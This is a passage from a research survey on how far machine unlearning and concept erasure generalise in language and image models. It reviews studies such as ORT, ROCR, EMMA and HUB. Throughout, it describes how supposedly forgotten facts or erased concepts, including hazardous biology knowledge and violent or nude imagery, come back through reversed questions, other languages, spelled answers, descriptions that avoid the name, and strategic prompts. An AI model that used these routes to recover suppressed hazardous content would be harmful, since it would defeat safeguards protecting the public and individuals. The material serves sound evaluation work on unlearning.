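The example treats the four prompts as separate, but a neural network uses the same parameters to answer all of them, and what it learns from some examples can carry over to others. Training against the concept at prompt 1 might therefore also suppress it at prompts 2 to 4, even though the objective doesn't include them.

A single training step shows when this should happen. A small step of size η that lowers log *p*(*y* | *x*) changes the log-probability of any other response *y′* to any other prompt *x′* by approximately

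$$\Delta \log p(y'\mid x') \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log p(y'\mid x').$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the unlisted response becomes less likely too. If they are perpendicular, its probability barely changes, and if they point in opposite directions, the response becomes more likely.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured this similarity in knowledge editing, which replaces a fact instead of removing it. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, for instance, the model should also change its answer about the language he mainly speaks. The more similar the gradients of two related facts, the better the edit carried over from one to the other, with a correlation of up to 0.85. This fits the formula but does not establish that similar gradients cause the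 spread. Qin and colleagues also note that editing methods that get over 90% of the edited facts right struggle to get half of the related ones right.

The best evidence for the objection comes from an unlearning study, *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on small random samples of the usual forget sets. Training on 5% of the hazardous biology texts from WMDP lowered a model's score on the test questions almost as much as training on all of them, provided it ran for longer. Even 1% was enough after more than 70 passes through the sample. The model lost no more general knowledge than it did with the full set. The effect held for NPO and for representation misdirection unlearning (RMU), a method that pushes the model's internal representations of the forget texts towards random values.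 So a forget set can be very incomplete and still produce broad forgetting on these benchmarks.

However, Pal and colleagues traced much of this effect to a small number of keywords in the forget texts. Unlearning tied to keywords will affect other texts that contain them, and may miss questions that avoid them. Peleg and colleagues found a clear example when they trained Llama-3.2-3B on direct questions about the Challenger disaster. After RMU, the model reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to "challenger". It gave only 4% of the facts correctly when asked directly, but all of them when the questions were reversed so that the shuttle's name was the answer.

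The paper's comparison of methods also bears on the third premise, because every method trained on the same direct questions. After NPO, the model still answered correctly on 16% of the facts when asked directly and 92% when asked in reverse. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, those figures were 0% and 8%. Its forgetting spread much further, but accuracy on the questions the model should still have answered fell from 51.1% to 23.8%, compared with 40.8% under NPO. The paper's own method, JensUn++, which trains the model to refuse, did best, with 0% and 4% on the facts to be forgotten and 47.1% accuracy on what the model should have kept. These results cover one topic and one small model, but they are evidence that forgetting can spread well beyond the listed questions and that the list does not determine how far.

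### Why the spread is not guaranteed

Large networks have enough parameters to change their behaviour on some inputs without changing it on others. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, compared image classifiers of different widths. In networks wide enough to fit all their training examples, unlearning changed the decisions close to the unlearned examples and had little effect on the rest. They count this as a success because they wanted to forget particular examples, but it is a drawback for someone who lists twenty prompts hoping to remove a concept everywhere. Because the experiments used classifiers, they show only that large networks can change this locally, and a generative language model may behave differently.

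Training on the retained data also does not move a network that fits all its data towards the model that retraining on the retained data alone would give. Both models already minimise the loss on the retained data. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) concludes that the gradient of this loss therefore contains no information about how to get from one to the other.

Some prompts that ask for the same fact also have dissimilar gradients. In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, Qin and colleagues found that gradient similarities between the two languages were close to zero, and edits made in one language carried over poorly to the other. By the formula above, lowering the probability of an English answer would barely change the probability of the Chinese one. Even within the training format, unlearning may affect the phrasing more than the fact. *Rethinking Benign Relearning*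 (2026) reports that standard unlearning mainly suppresses a template of wording and leaves knowledge of the key terms largely intact.

One remedy is to add the missing prompts to the training data. Peleg and colleagues added reverse questions and a more detailed retain set, which cut the share of facts that the model could still recall in reverse after NPO from 92% to 0%. Little of this improvement came from unlearning spreading to untrained prompts, since the training data now included reverse questions. With the same data, RMU still left 96% of the facts recallable in reverse.

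### Why the spread can do harm

Gradient similarity reflects how a model stores information, which only roughly matches the boundary of a concept. Qin and colleagues found that a statement and its negation have very similar gradients. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", which contradicts the edit.

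Unlearning can overshoot in the same way. Peleg and colleagues asked their models which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered "L". After training on the direct questions about the disaster, the NPO model answered "C". The question has nothing to do with space flight, but the word "Challenger" appeared in that training data only in material to be forgotten.

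Accuracy fell more on facts close to the target. The original model answered 44% of questions about the shuttle's other history, such as the year of its first flight. This fell to 16% after NPO and to zero after both gradient ascent with a retain loss and JensUn++. The good average for JensUn++ had concealed this loss. Forgetting extended to the reverse questions about the disaster, but also to every tested fact about the shuttle itself.

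The usual explanation for damage to related knowledge is entanglement, the overlap between a model's representations of the target and of related concepts. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) gives the intuition that removing one body of knowledge without damaging another is harder when the two share a lot of structure in the network. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adds that an edit is more likely to disturb facts that should stay the same when many of them lie close together. Training harder to reach unlisted prompts therefore also risks disturbing neighbouring facts, and the loss on the listed pairs doesn't measure the effect on either.

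### When listed outputs are the right target

These objections do not apply to the pair objective when the target is a particular output, most clearly a memorised passage that a model must not reproduce word for word. Only that passage breaks the rule, so there are no other outputs for training to miss. Since the text before each token acts as its prompt, training on a 500-token passage also covers about 500 prompts, including the opening lines that someone trying to extract the passage would probably use.

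The supporting evidence comes from a single benchmark, MUSE-News. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* reports a score for how well a model continues the benchmark's original articles verbatim. NPO with a retain loss cut this score from 58.4 to 1.2, well below the 20.8 of a retrained model, but the model kept most of its knowledge of the articles' content. This is a failure for someone who wants the knowledge removed, but it may be close to ideal for a publisher worried about copying, because copyright protects an article's expression and not its facts, as Bogen and colleagues explain. They also caution that no formula can determine when two works are "substantially similar" in the legal sense. If the publisher also objects to close paraphrases, the developer again has to deal with many outputs.

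*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studies linear models and small networks whose training examples are nearly orthogonal, so they have almost nothing in common. It proves that a single gradient ascent step of the right size on the examples to be forgotten brings the model close to one retrained without them. Because the examples barely overlap, removing the contribution of one hardly affects the others. A concept is close to the opposite case, since it consists of what many examples have in common.

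The list can also be complete if an app lets users choose only from a few dozen fixed prompts. Its developer can then train on all of them, so a prompt-level objective covers everything users can ask.

A phone number falls between these cases. It has only a few written forms, so a developer can list nearly all the outputs that reveal it. But people can ask for it by its owner's name, job or address, or give the first six digits and let the model continue, and no list will contain every such prompt.

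## Evidence from language models

Researchers can test how far unlearning generalizes by asking a model for the same fact in several formats. Ye and colleagues built a benchmark for this called ORT. Its targets are 200 famous people, such as Stephen King, whom language models learned about in their ordinary training. Ye and colleagues unlearned one person at a time from two models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and averaged the results over the first 100 people.

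### One fact in four formats

ORT uses four question formats for each person. Direct questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences require the answer in its usual words. Multiple-choice questions cover the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank sentences, but the model answers with a letter. Spelling questions cover the same facts as the direct questions, but the model writes the answer one character at a time, which uses different tokens. For every question, Ye and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer before and after unlearning.

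The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced the probability of the correct answer in Llama3. The last column shows this reduction for direct questions about facts the model should have kept. The last row is Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), the remedy Ye and colleagues propose.

| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelling | Facts to keep (direct question) |
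|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.47 | 48.95 | 20.03 | 14.62 | 8.43 |
| NPO | 46.81 | 53.37 | 19.63 | 17.33 | 6.35 |
| Refusal tuning | 58.12 | 34.03 | 5.67 | 19.23 | 48.11 |
| DPO | 48.89 | 27.32 | 4.45 | 11.63 | 33.03 |
| ROCR | 71.47 | 59.62 | 24.50 | 28.72 | 3.47 |

The size of the cuts depends heavily on the format of the question. If unlearning had removed the facts themselves, the cuts would be large in every format. Ye and colleagues call this dependence Form-Dependent Bias and distinguish two patterns.

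The first, cross-task transfer failure, mainly affects refusal tuning and DPO. Refusal tuning cut the answer's probability by 58% on direct questions, which resemble its training data, but by less than 6% on multiple choice. The model also became 48% less likely to answer direct questions about other subjects (last column), which suggests that much of what it had learned was to refuse questions in that format, whoever they were about. A prompt-level objective allows this because it doesn't specify which feature of a prompt should trigger the refusal. On general tests, too, refusal tuning and DPO had little effect on multiple choice (MMLU and TruthfulQA) but clearly lowered scores on open questions (TriviaQA).

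The second pattern, unseen-token generalisation failure, also affects methods that train on running text. Gradient ascent and NPO did about equally well on direct questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences, so they depend less on the format of the question. But their effect fell by more than half when the answer required different tokens. Gradient ascent cut the probability of an answer by 42% when it was in its usual words and by 15% when it was spelled out. One would expect this from an objective that lowers the probability of particular strings.

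The multiple-choice figures need careful reading because the questions include the right answer among the options, so the model only has to recognise it and will sometimes guess correctly. If there are four options, a model with no knowledge of the answer would still give the correct letter a probability of about 0.25. Llama3 started at 0.71, so complete forgetting would cut that probability by about 65%. Refusal tuning is still far from that, and gradient ascent and NPO showed a similar weakness on the spelling questions, which do not include the answer.

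In Mistral, NPO cut the probability of the target facts by 80% on spelling questions, but it also cut the probability of facts the model should have kept by 72%, so most of the apparent forgetting was a general loss of ability. On multiple choice, refusal tuning did better than gradient ascent (11% against 3%), whereas gradient ascent did better in Llama3. Results for both models depended on the question format, but the format in which a given method did worst sometimes differed between them.

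The reductions were moderate even in the formats closest to training. Ye and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and ran every method for five passes through the data instead of stopping each at the same level of forgetting. Longer training might have extended the forgetting to more formats, probably with more damage.

A low multiple-choice score can also be misleading. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on research by Anthropic, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had known when researchers compared the answers' text instead of their letters. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten certain facts, but changed questions and strategic prompts brought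 the facts back. This happened in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues warn against reading too much into such failures. Some evaluations give the model so much new information that they may reteach it the content, and results vary widely between tasks. The first problem hardly applies to ORT, because most of its questions simply ask for the fact. The second is Form-Dependent Bias as a tester encounters it, since success or failure in one format is little evidence of the result in another.

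### Redirecting one person to another

Ye and colleagues reason that every question about Stephen King, however it is worded, has to activate the model's representation of King, so ROCR edits that representation. The method relies on earlier research into how language models recall facts. In the early layers, attention, which moves information between tokens, gathers the text's information about a person at the last token of the name. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) then add information about that person stored in the model. Each MLP computes a list of activations, and a matrix *W* turns them into an output that the model adds to its hidden state, the running representation it passes from layer to layer.

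To redirect King to Donald Trump, ROCR takes three steps:

1. It runs five sentences containing King's name through the model and averages the activations at the last token of the name. Call the result $k_f$.
2. It averages the hidden states for each of the two names, which gives $h_f$ for King and $h_t$ for Trump. The difference $h_t - h_f$ is the direction from one to the other.
3. It changes *W* so that $k_f$ produces its old output plus this difference. To protect everything else, it first collects activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries and builds a matrix *P* that removes from the update every direction those activations use.

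For a single name, the formula for the change to *W* simplifies, and the output for any activation *u* shifts by

$$\Delta u = \frac{k_f^{\top} P u}{1 + k_f^{\top} P k_f}\,(h_t - h_f).$$

For the Wikipedia activations, *Pu* is zero, so the output doesn't change. For King's name, if $k_f^{\top} P k_f$ is large, the fraction is close to 1 and the output moves nearly all the way. For any other input, the shift depends on how much its activation overlaps with that of King's name, as in Unified Concept Editing.

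In the main experiments, ROCR edits layers 4 to 6. An edit takes 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO, and requires no collection of texts about the person. ROCR made Llama3 forget more than the other four methods did in every format, with a loss of at most 8% on facts to be kept. In Mistral, it caused the most forgetting on direct questions and multiple choice. NPO caused more forgetting on fill-in-the-blank sentences (55% against 45%), but it also caused a 32% loss on facts to be kept, compared with 6% for ROCR.

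The edited model gives fluent answers about the wrong person. When asked for King's first novel, it answers with Trump's *The Art of the Deal*, and another of its answers has King's family settling in Queens when he was 11. Redirecting to famous people worked better than redirecting to obscure ones. The video game *Minecraft* also worked well as a replacement, and random noise was only slightly less effective. A version that pushes the representation towards a refusal did best on direct questions, but its results varied more between formats, much as those of refusal tuning did.

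ROCR reduces Form-Dependent Bias but does not remove it. In Llama3, its cuts range from 71% on direct questions to 25% on multiple choice, where the correct letter still has a probability of 0.54.

A more basic reason to doubt that redirection amounts to erasure is that ROCR changes what the model retrieves when it reads a name, but does not target the facts about King stored elsewhere in the network. The question "Who wrote *Carrie*?" does not mention King, so by the formula above, the edit affects it only as far as its activations overlap with those of his name. If the overlap is small, the model can still answer "Stephen King". Ye and colleagues show that the edited model withstands five harder prompts, with role play and added hints, but all five mention King by name. On this evidence, redirection suppresses the concept without erasing it, though it covers far more prompts than a list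 does because the trigger is a name and not a particular question.

Redirection also makes the model generate false statements about a real person. False output might be acceptable if the target is a dangerous technique, but a private individual who asks to be forgotten may not want a stranger's biography attached to their name. Ye and colleagues suggest that developers could train a model on a fictional person from the start and use that person as a neutral replacement.

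### Facts the model can work out

Even if unlearning covered every wording of a question, the model would still have related knowledge from which it may be able to infer the answer. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, using six unlearning methods on models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For example, after a model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, a chain question asks on which continent he held citizenship. The question doesn't mention France, so the model has to combine the forgotten fact with one it still knows.

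Chains are one of six forms of reasoning in the benchmark. The others apply a general rule to a case, refer to someone by an alias, ask what several conditions have in common, eliminate alternatives, or work backwards from a false consequence to a false premise. Qian and colleagues score each form by the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removed:

$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}.$$

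In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NPO removed 72% of the accuracy on direct questions and 61% on chains, but only 31% on elimination and 27% on backward reasoning. Task-vector unlearning, which subtracts the parameter change produced by training on the unwanted material, removed 59% on direct questions and 64% on chains, but only 35% on elimination and 28% on backward reasoning. Most earlier benchmarks use only direct questions or chains, so they would have overstated how well both methods work.

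However, indirect questions sometimes reveal less retained knowledge than direct ones. After gradient ascent, the same model lost 72% of its accuracy on direct questions, 83% on chains and 89% on backward reasoning. By contrast, a method that shifts the model's attention away from important words in the forget set raised accuracy on backward questions by 44%. For all three models, elimination questions were among the hardest to suppress with gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, but often among the easiest with methods that target specific tokens.

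Some of the accuracy that remains after unlearning may come from guessing. A model that never learned Louis Joseph's citizenship could guess "Europe" from his name, and an elimination question rules out some of the wrong answers. The forget-quality score cannot separate these guesses from leaks because it compares the model with the same model before unlearning, not with a model trained only on the retained data.

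*Making LLMs Truly Forget* measures the supporting facts directly. In the Harry Potter books, for instance, the target fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows from Arthur Weasley being the father of both. The experiments used 100 such target facts in each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. Each chain of supporting facts scores 1 if the model gets any link wrong after unlearning. Otherwise, the score is the proportion by which the model's confidence in the weakest link has fallen.

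When NPO trained only on the target facts, the average score was 0.79 for Qwen and 0.57 for Gemma. Training against one fact had therefore weakened many surrounding facts that were not in the training data, which is good evidence for the objection that forgetting generalises. But those runs updated all the parameters. With LoRA, the same objective on the same facts scored −0.17 in Qwen, which means that confidence in the supporting chains rose on average. The difference in how far forgetting spread therefore can't be explained by the training facts or the loss.

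A developer can add the supporting facts to the list. Training Gemma with NPO against all those the search had found raised its score to 1.00, but reduced its scores for nearby facts and for general reasoning to zero. The proposed compromise, DUMIC, gives each fact a weight that increases with the model's confidence in it, then looks for the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain it has found. In the Weasley example, forgetting either that Arthur is Ron's father or that he is Ginny's would be enough.

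With NPO, DUMIC scored 0.70 in Gemma and 0.93 in Qwen. Gemma kept its original answers to 90% of questions about nearby facts. Qwen kept 78%, down from 89% when NPO trained on the targets alone. The method also became less effective as the list of targets grew. Averaged over five unlearning objectives, Qwen's score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200, possibly because the search found fewer of the chains behind the additional facts. Since the score is based on each link separately, it does not measure how often the model would draw the inference.

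### Other languages

Translation changes the words of a question but not its meaning. If a model stores a fact in parameters shared across languages, unlearning it in one language should carry over to the others. Earlier studies that applied unlearning in English and tested the models in other languages found limited and inconsistent transfer, according to *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

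Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated the TOFU questions about invented authors into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in one language, used DPO to unlearn 1% of the authors in the same or another language, and scored how well its answers agreed with the correct ones. A model that had learned the facts in English scored 93 out of 100 on English questions. Unlearning in English lowered this to 3, but unlearning in German left it at 76 and in Chinese at 86.

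Unlearning in English worked better on facts learned in some other languages. It lowered the score from 99 to 44 for facts learned and tested in Turkish, and from 90 to 49 in German. The score fell only from 95 to 85 in Russian and did not change in Chinese. Transfer was generally strongest between languages that share a script or a family. The most informative comparisons are those that test facts in the language they were learned in, because scores in the other languages were 16 or lower even before unlearning, which left little to forget.

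Xiang and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations before and after unlearning. The early layers, where languages share a representation, stayed largely intact. Most of the change was in the later layers, which turn that representation into words. This fits the pattern in ORT, where unlearning acted more on the tokens of an answer than on the knowledge behind it.

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, reached similar results with 174 combinations of language and script. It stopped each method at about the same level of forgetting in the training language and compared the result with a retain-only model, so that no method scored better just for training harder. It then counted in how many other languages the model had lost at least 90% of the access it gained from fine-tuning.

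| Method | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 71.1% | 26.2% |

Gradient ascent looks best here partly because it overshot. When both the question and the answer were in another language, it removed 110.5% of the access on average, so the correct answers became less likely than in a model that had never seen the facts. When only the question was in another language, all three methods removed between 91% and 96% on average. RMU and SimNPO removed less when the answer was also in another language, which again suggests that forgetting depends on the answer's tokens.

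However, changing the question alone can sometimes be enough to recover an unlearned answer. Skow and colleagues give the example of a Hindi question about an invented author's genre. After unlearning with the question in Latin letters, the correct answer's probability fell from 0.54 to below 0.001 for that version, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 for the same question in Hindi's own script.

Unlearning in one language sometimes causes forgetting in all of them. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), gradient ascent in English or Japanese made the target facts almost inaccessible in every language tested, though strong forgetting often came from broad damage to the model's knowledge. Forgetting that transferred from one language to another did not always transfer in the other direction. NPO in Arabic preserved much of the knowledge the model was meant to keep in Arabic (0.596) but almost none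 of it in other languages (0.030). *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found the same asymmetry in three model families.

Unlearning in every language would close these gaps, but Skow and colleagues found that it did more damage to retained facts and to the model's ability to write in several languages. They instead train on a few languages whose internal representations best match those of the rest. Compared with a uniform choice of languages, this reduced the remaining access to unlearned knowledge in untrained languages by 8% to 27%. The method still relies on forgetting to spread from the trained languages to the others, and Qiu and colleagues note that unlearning in one language can even reinforce harmful content in others.

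### The size of the models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. In their survey, Qiu and colleagues found that most unlearning experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The two models in the ORT experiments and the two that Xiang and colleagues tested are also below that size. The main exceptions are the studies of inference, which used models with up to 32 billion parameters.

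Unlearning was also uneven in those larger models, but it showed no clear trend with size. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent removed 72% of the accuracy on direct questions at 8 billion parameters, 29% at 14 billion and 18% at 32 billion, while NPO removed 72%, 28% and 59%. The smallest model was a Llama and the other two were Qwen models, so differences between the families may explain part of the variation.

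Outside researchers cannot run these experiments on closed commercial models because the methods need access to the parameters. If a more capable model represents a fact more consistently across formats and languages, it might also forget that fact more consistently, but better reasoning could let it reconstruct the fact from fewer remaining clues.

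## Evidence from text-to-image models

A language model can sometimes guess an answer from clues in the question. Image models mostly avoid this problem, since they are very unlikely to draw a recognisable giraffe by luck. To test an edited model, researchers generate pictures from a prompt and check whether the concept appears, usually with an automatic classifier. The simplest tests use prompts that any user might type.

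### Subclasses and combinations

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) introduces SEE, a benchmark built from 79 everyday objects. Each object has 64 prompts, which consist of its name alone and its name with every combination of size, colour and material, such as "small red wooden cup". The objects fall into 11 superclasses, such as "vehicle" for "car" and "food" for "pizza". Someone who erases "vehicle" presumably also wants to erase "car" and "red car".

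Saha and colleagues tested UCE, ESD and four other erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. RECE makes the same kind of direct edit as UCE, but repeats it for embeddings that still produce the concept. MACE combines an attention edit with small trained modules, SPM trains a small adapter, and AdvUnlearn trains against prompts chosen to defeat the erasure. The researchers generated four images per prompt with each edited model, then used CLIP and three visual question-answering models to check what the images showed.

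The methods worked well when the prompt was just the object's name. After UCE, RECE, MACE or SPM had erased "cup", for example, CLIP found a cup in fewer than 10% of images. But more detailed prompts often brought the object back. All the methods could stop a model from drawing "a bird" but still let it draw a red bird. Across all objects and all 64 prompts, the erased object appeared in 23% of images after RECE and 34% after SPM, compared with 93% before editing. It appeared more often the further the prompt was from the object's name alone.

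Some objects were much harder to erase than others. After RECE, cars still appeared in 68% of images and forks in only 13%. Part of that gap existed before editing, because the original model drew a recognisable car 95% of the time and a fork 37% of the time. Relative to those rates, about 71% of the cars and 35% of the forks survived.

Erasing a superclass did even less to the objects within it. For seven of the 11 superclasses, all six methods left the superclass recognisable in more than 80% of images when the prompt named a member or one of its variants. With "vehicle" erased, the figure was between 92% and 95%, barely below the original model's 96%. The largest falls were for "kitchen", from 95% to between 59% and 66%, and "indoor", from 86% to between 57% and 62%. The classifier may explain some of these falls, because both words describe places, and a picture of a fork can lose its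 kitchen background and still show the fork.

One response is to erase every variant, as Saha and colleagues did with the 63 variants of "couch". When they erased all the variants at once, every edited model still drew couches. Erasing them one after another worked much better, although RECE and MACE still produced couch-like objects. A complete list of prompts was therefore not enough by itself, even for this small, regular set.

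### A region of embeddings

After a model has been edited to erase birds, adding the word "red" to the prompt can bring a bird back because CLIP mixes information between words. The denoiser receives a slightly different vector for "bird" in "a red bird" than for "bird" alone, and an edit that changes the output for one vector may not fully change it for the other.

Pham and colleagues measured how far an embedding can move before the concept disappears. They added random noise to the embeddings of "a photo of Cassette Player" and "a photo of Church" in unedited Stable Diffusion, then used an image classifier to label the generated images. The table shows the percentage of images for which the correct label was the classifier's first prediction (top 1) or among its first five (top 5).

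| Noise ratio | Cassette player, top 1 | Cassette player, top 5 | Church, top 1 | Church, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 97 | 86 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 74 | 75 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 37 | 38 | 54 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At a noise ratio of 0.3, the model still drew a church most of the time, although no real prompt would produce that exact embedding. The concept therefore occupies a region around the original prompt's embedding rather than a single point, and the effect fades gradually towards the region's edge. The evidence is weaker for cassette players, which were the classifier's top prediction only 5% of the time even without noise, probably because its labels also include "cassette" and "tape player".

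Pham and colleagues infer that an edit aimed at one keyword may leave the surrounding region under-constrained. The test is consistent with this but cannot establish it, because it says nothing about how an edited model treats the same noisy embeddings. For UCE, the formula given earlier for a single edit suggests that random noise should hardly matter. Let *e* be the target's embedding, *a* the anchor's, and *n* some noise of about the same length as *e*. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so $e^{\top}(e+n)$ is close to $\lVert e\rVert^2$. With a small penalty λ, the edited output is then

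$$W(e+n) \approx W_0(e+n) + (W_0 a - W_0 e) = W_0(a+n).$$

The edited model should treat a noisy "church" as an equally noisy version of the anchor. The edit covers this part of the region even though the developer listed only one point in it.

Unlike random noise, rewording a prompt moves its embedding in a particular direction, often a long way. A description of a steeple and rows of pews, for example, may overlap very little with the word "church". Researchers have to test such prompts on edited models to find out whether the edit works on them.

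### Descriptions that avoid the name

In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) prompted text-to-image models for 206 concepts, including objects, celebrities, painters' styles and company logos. They asked for each concept by name, by synonym where one existed, and through short and long descriptions that ChatGPT wrote without using the name. One description of a dog was "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". According to the paper's supplement, four native English speakers who checked a sample of the descriptions picked the right concept out of five options for 91% of the short ones and 93% of the long ones.

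The table shows the percentage of images in which the object still appeared, averaged over 79 objects. All the models are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Model | Name | Synonym | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.3 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 83.5 | 59.4 | 74.3 | 78.8 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 26.2 |
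| MACE | 1.4 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 |

MACE almost eliminated the objects when the prompt named them, but they reappeared in 30% of images when the prompt gave a long description. ESD showed a similar rise, from 10% to 38%. MACE would rank well ahead of UCE in a test that used only names, but UCE did slightly better on both kinds of description.

The choice of anchor probably explains some of UCE's weakness on names. Wei and colleagues redirected each object to a broader category with UCE (for example, "cat" to "animal") but to "sky" with MACE. A model that treats "cat" as "animal" will sometimes draw a cat. Concept Ablation, which hardly worked on objects, may also have been at a disadvantage, because the experiments used the variant that Kumari and colleagues had found slower to learn.

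These results also support the objection that unlearning generalises. None of the long descriptions named the object, but UCE still cut its appearances from 77% to 26%. General damage to the model cannot explain this, since the edited model drew other, randomly chosen objects almost as often as before (93%, down from 94%). The edit therefore spread well beyond the listed word, but not far enough to erase the object.

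In other categories, the scores need to be compared with the unedited model's results. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the right celebrity from a long description only 7.5% of the time, so there was little to erase. After every edit, celebrities were absent from at least 85% of the images generated from descriptions, but this is weak evidence that the edits worked. The scores for painters' styles have much the same problem.

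Logos are a somewhat better test. UCE reduced how often they appeared by 85% (from 42.7% to 6.4%) when the prompt named the brand, but by only 27% (from 15.8% to 11.5%) when the prompt described the logo at length. The gap was similar for unsafe content such as violence and self-harm, which MACE reduced by 65% when the prompt named the category and by 12% when the prompt was a long description.

Small differences in these figures may not mean much, because classifiers are less reliable on images from edited models. The supplement to *EMMA* compares the classifier's object labels with labels assigned by hand. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the classifier scored 0.97 on images from the original model and about 0.68 on images from three edited models.

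*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested fewer concepts with many more prompts. Its benchmark, HUB, covers 33 concepts with 16,000 prompts each, and the paper uses it to compare seven unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A language model wrote about 10,000 of the prompts for each concept by combining features such as clothing, surroundings and actions.

HUB's prompts for celebrities, styles and cartoon characters still name the target, so they mainly test whether an edit works when the name appears in a longer sentence. The celebrity edits held up, with every method cutting the share of images that showed the right person from 63% to below 9%. Painters' styles appeared in 4% to 41% of images, depending on the method, compared with 64% before editing. Concept Ablation had the highest rate, 41%, but it had left styles in only 14% of images when Wei and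 colleagues used a bare prompt of the form "a photo in the style of" the painter. The two studies used different detectors, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a longer sentence alone can weaken an edit.

HUB's other three concepts are nudity, violence and disturbing content. Their prompts describe scenes, such as a city under bombardment, and often don't name the category. The original model produced the unwanted content in 65% of images. The best-performing method, Receler, which adds a small trained adapter, still left it in 27%. UCE left it in 60%, although it had reduced celebrities to 0.1%.

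Naming alone can't explain this contrast, because violence takes many more forms than one actor's face does. *EMMA* offers a cleaner comparison, since it uses prompts that name a concept and prompts that describe the same concept. Moon and colleagues suggest that unsafe content is hard to remove because it is associated with a wide range of words, which means a short list covers little of the concept.

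HUB also includes translations of 1,000 prompts per concept into five European languages. Concept Ablation left celebrities in 2% of images for English prompts and 13% for translated ones. MACE reduced unsafe content from 65% to 34% of images for English prompts. For translated prompts, the rate was 32% before the edit and 35% after it, so the edit had no measurable benefit. As with language models, an edit made in English may carry over poorly to other languages.

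### Whether the ability remains

A model may stop drawing a concept under ordinary prompts because it has lost the ability, or because those prompts no longer trigger it. Three studies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 tested whether the ability remained.

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues applied a standard close to erasure. They examined models edited by nine methods to remove concepts such as churches, parachutes and Van Gogh's style. With all nine methods, the edited models could still generate close copies of pictures showing the erased concept. The starting noise that produced these copies was often about as typical as the noise that produces ordinary images.

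However, a user will practically never draw a particular starting point, even a typical one, because each is an array of more than 16,000 random numbers. Whether the concept has been erased depends on the combined probability of all the starting points that lead to it, which the study did not estimate. The study did find several very different starting points for the same picture, so the copies did not depend on a single one.

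The test also partly measures a model's general ability to reproduce pictures. When Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small squares and shuffled them, the edited model could still reproduce the result, though much less accurately. A model might therefore copy a picture of a church without having kept any concept of a church. The study shows that edited models can still output such pictures, but not that they are reasonably likely to do so.

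In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways an edit might work. In avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the model towards the concept, but the model can still generate it. In removal, images of the concept become unlikely however the model is steered. They applied seven erasure methods to ten objects and three painters' styles, then used several independent tests to look for traces of each concept.

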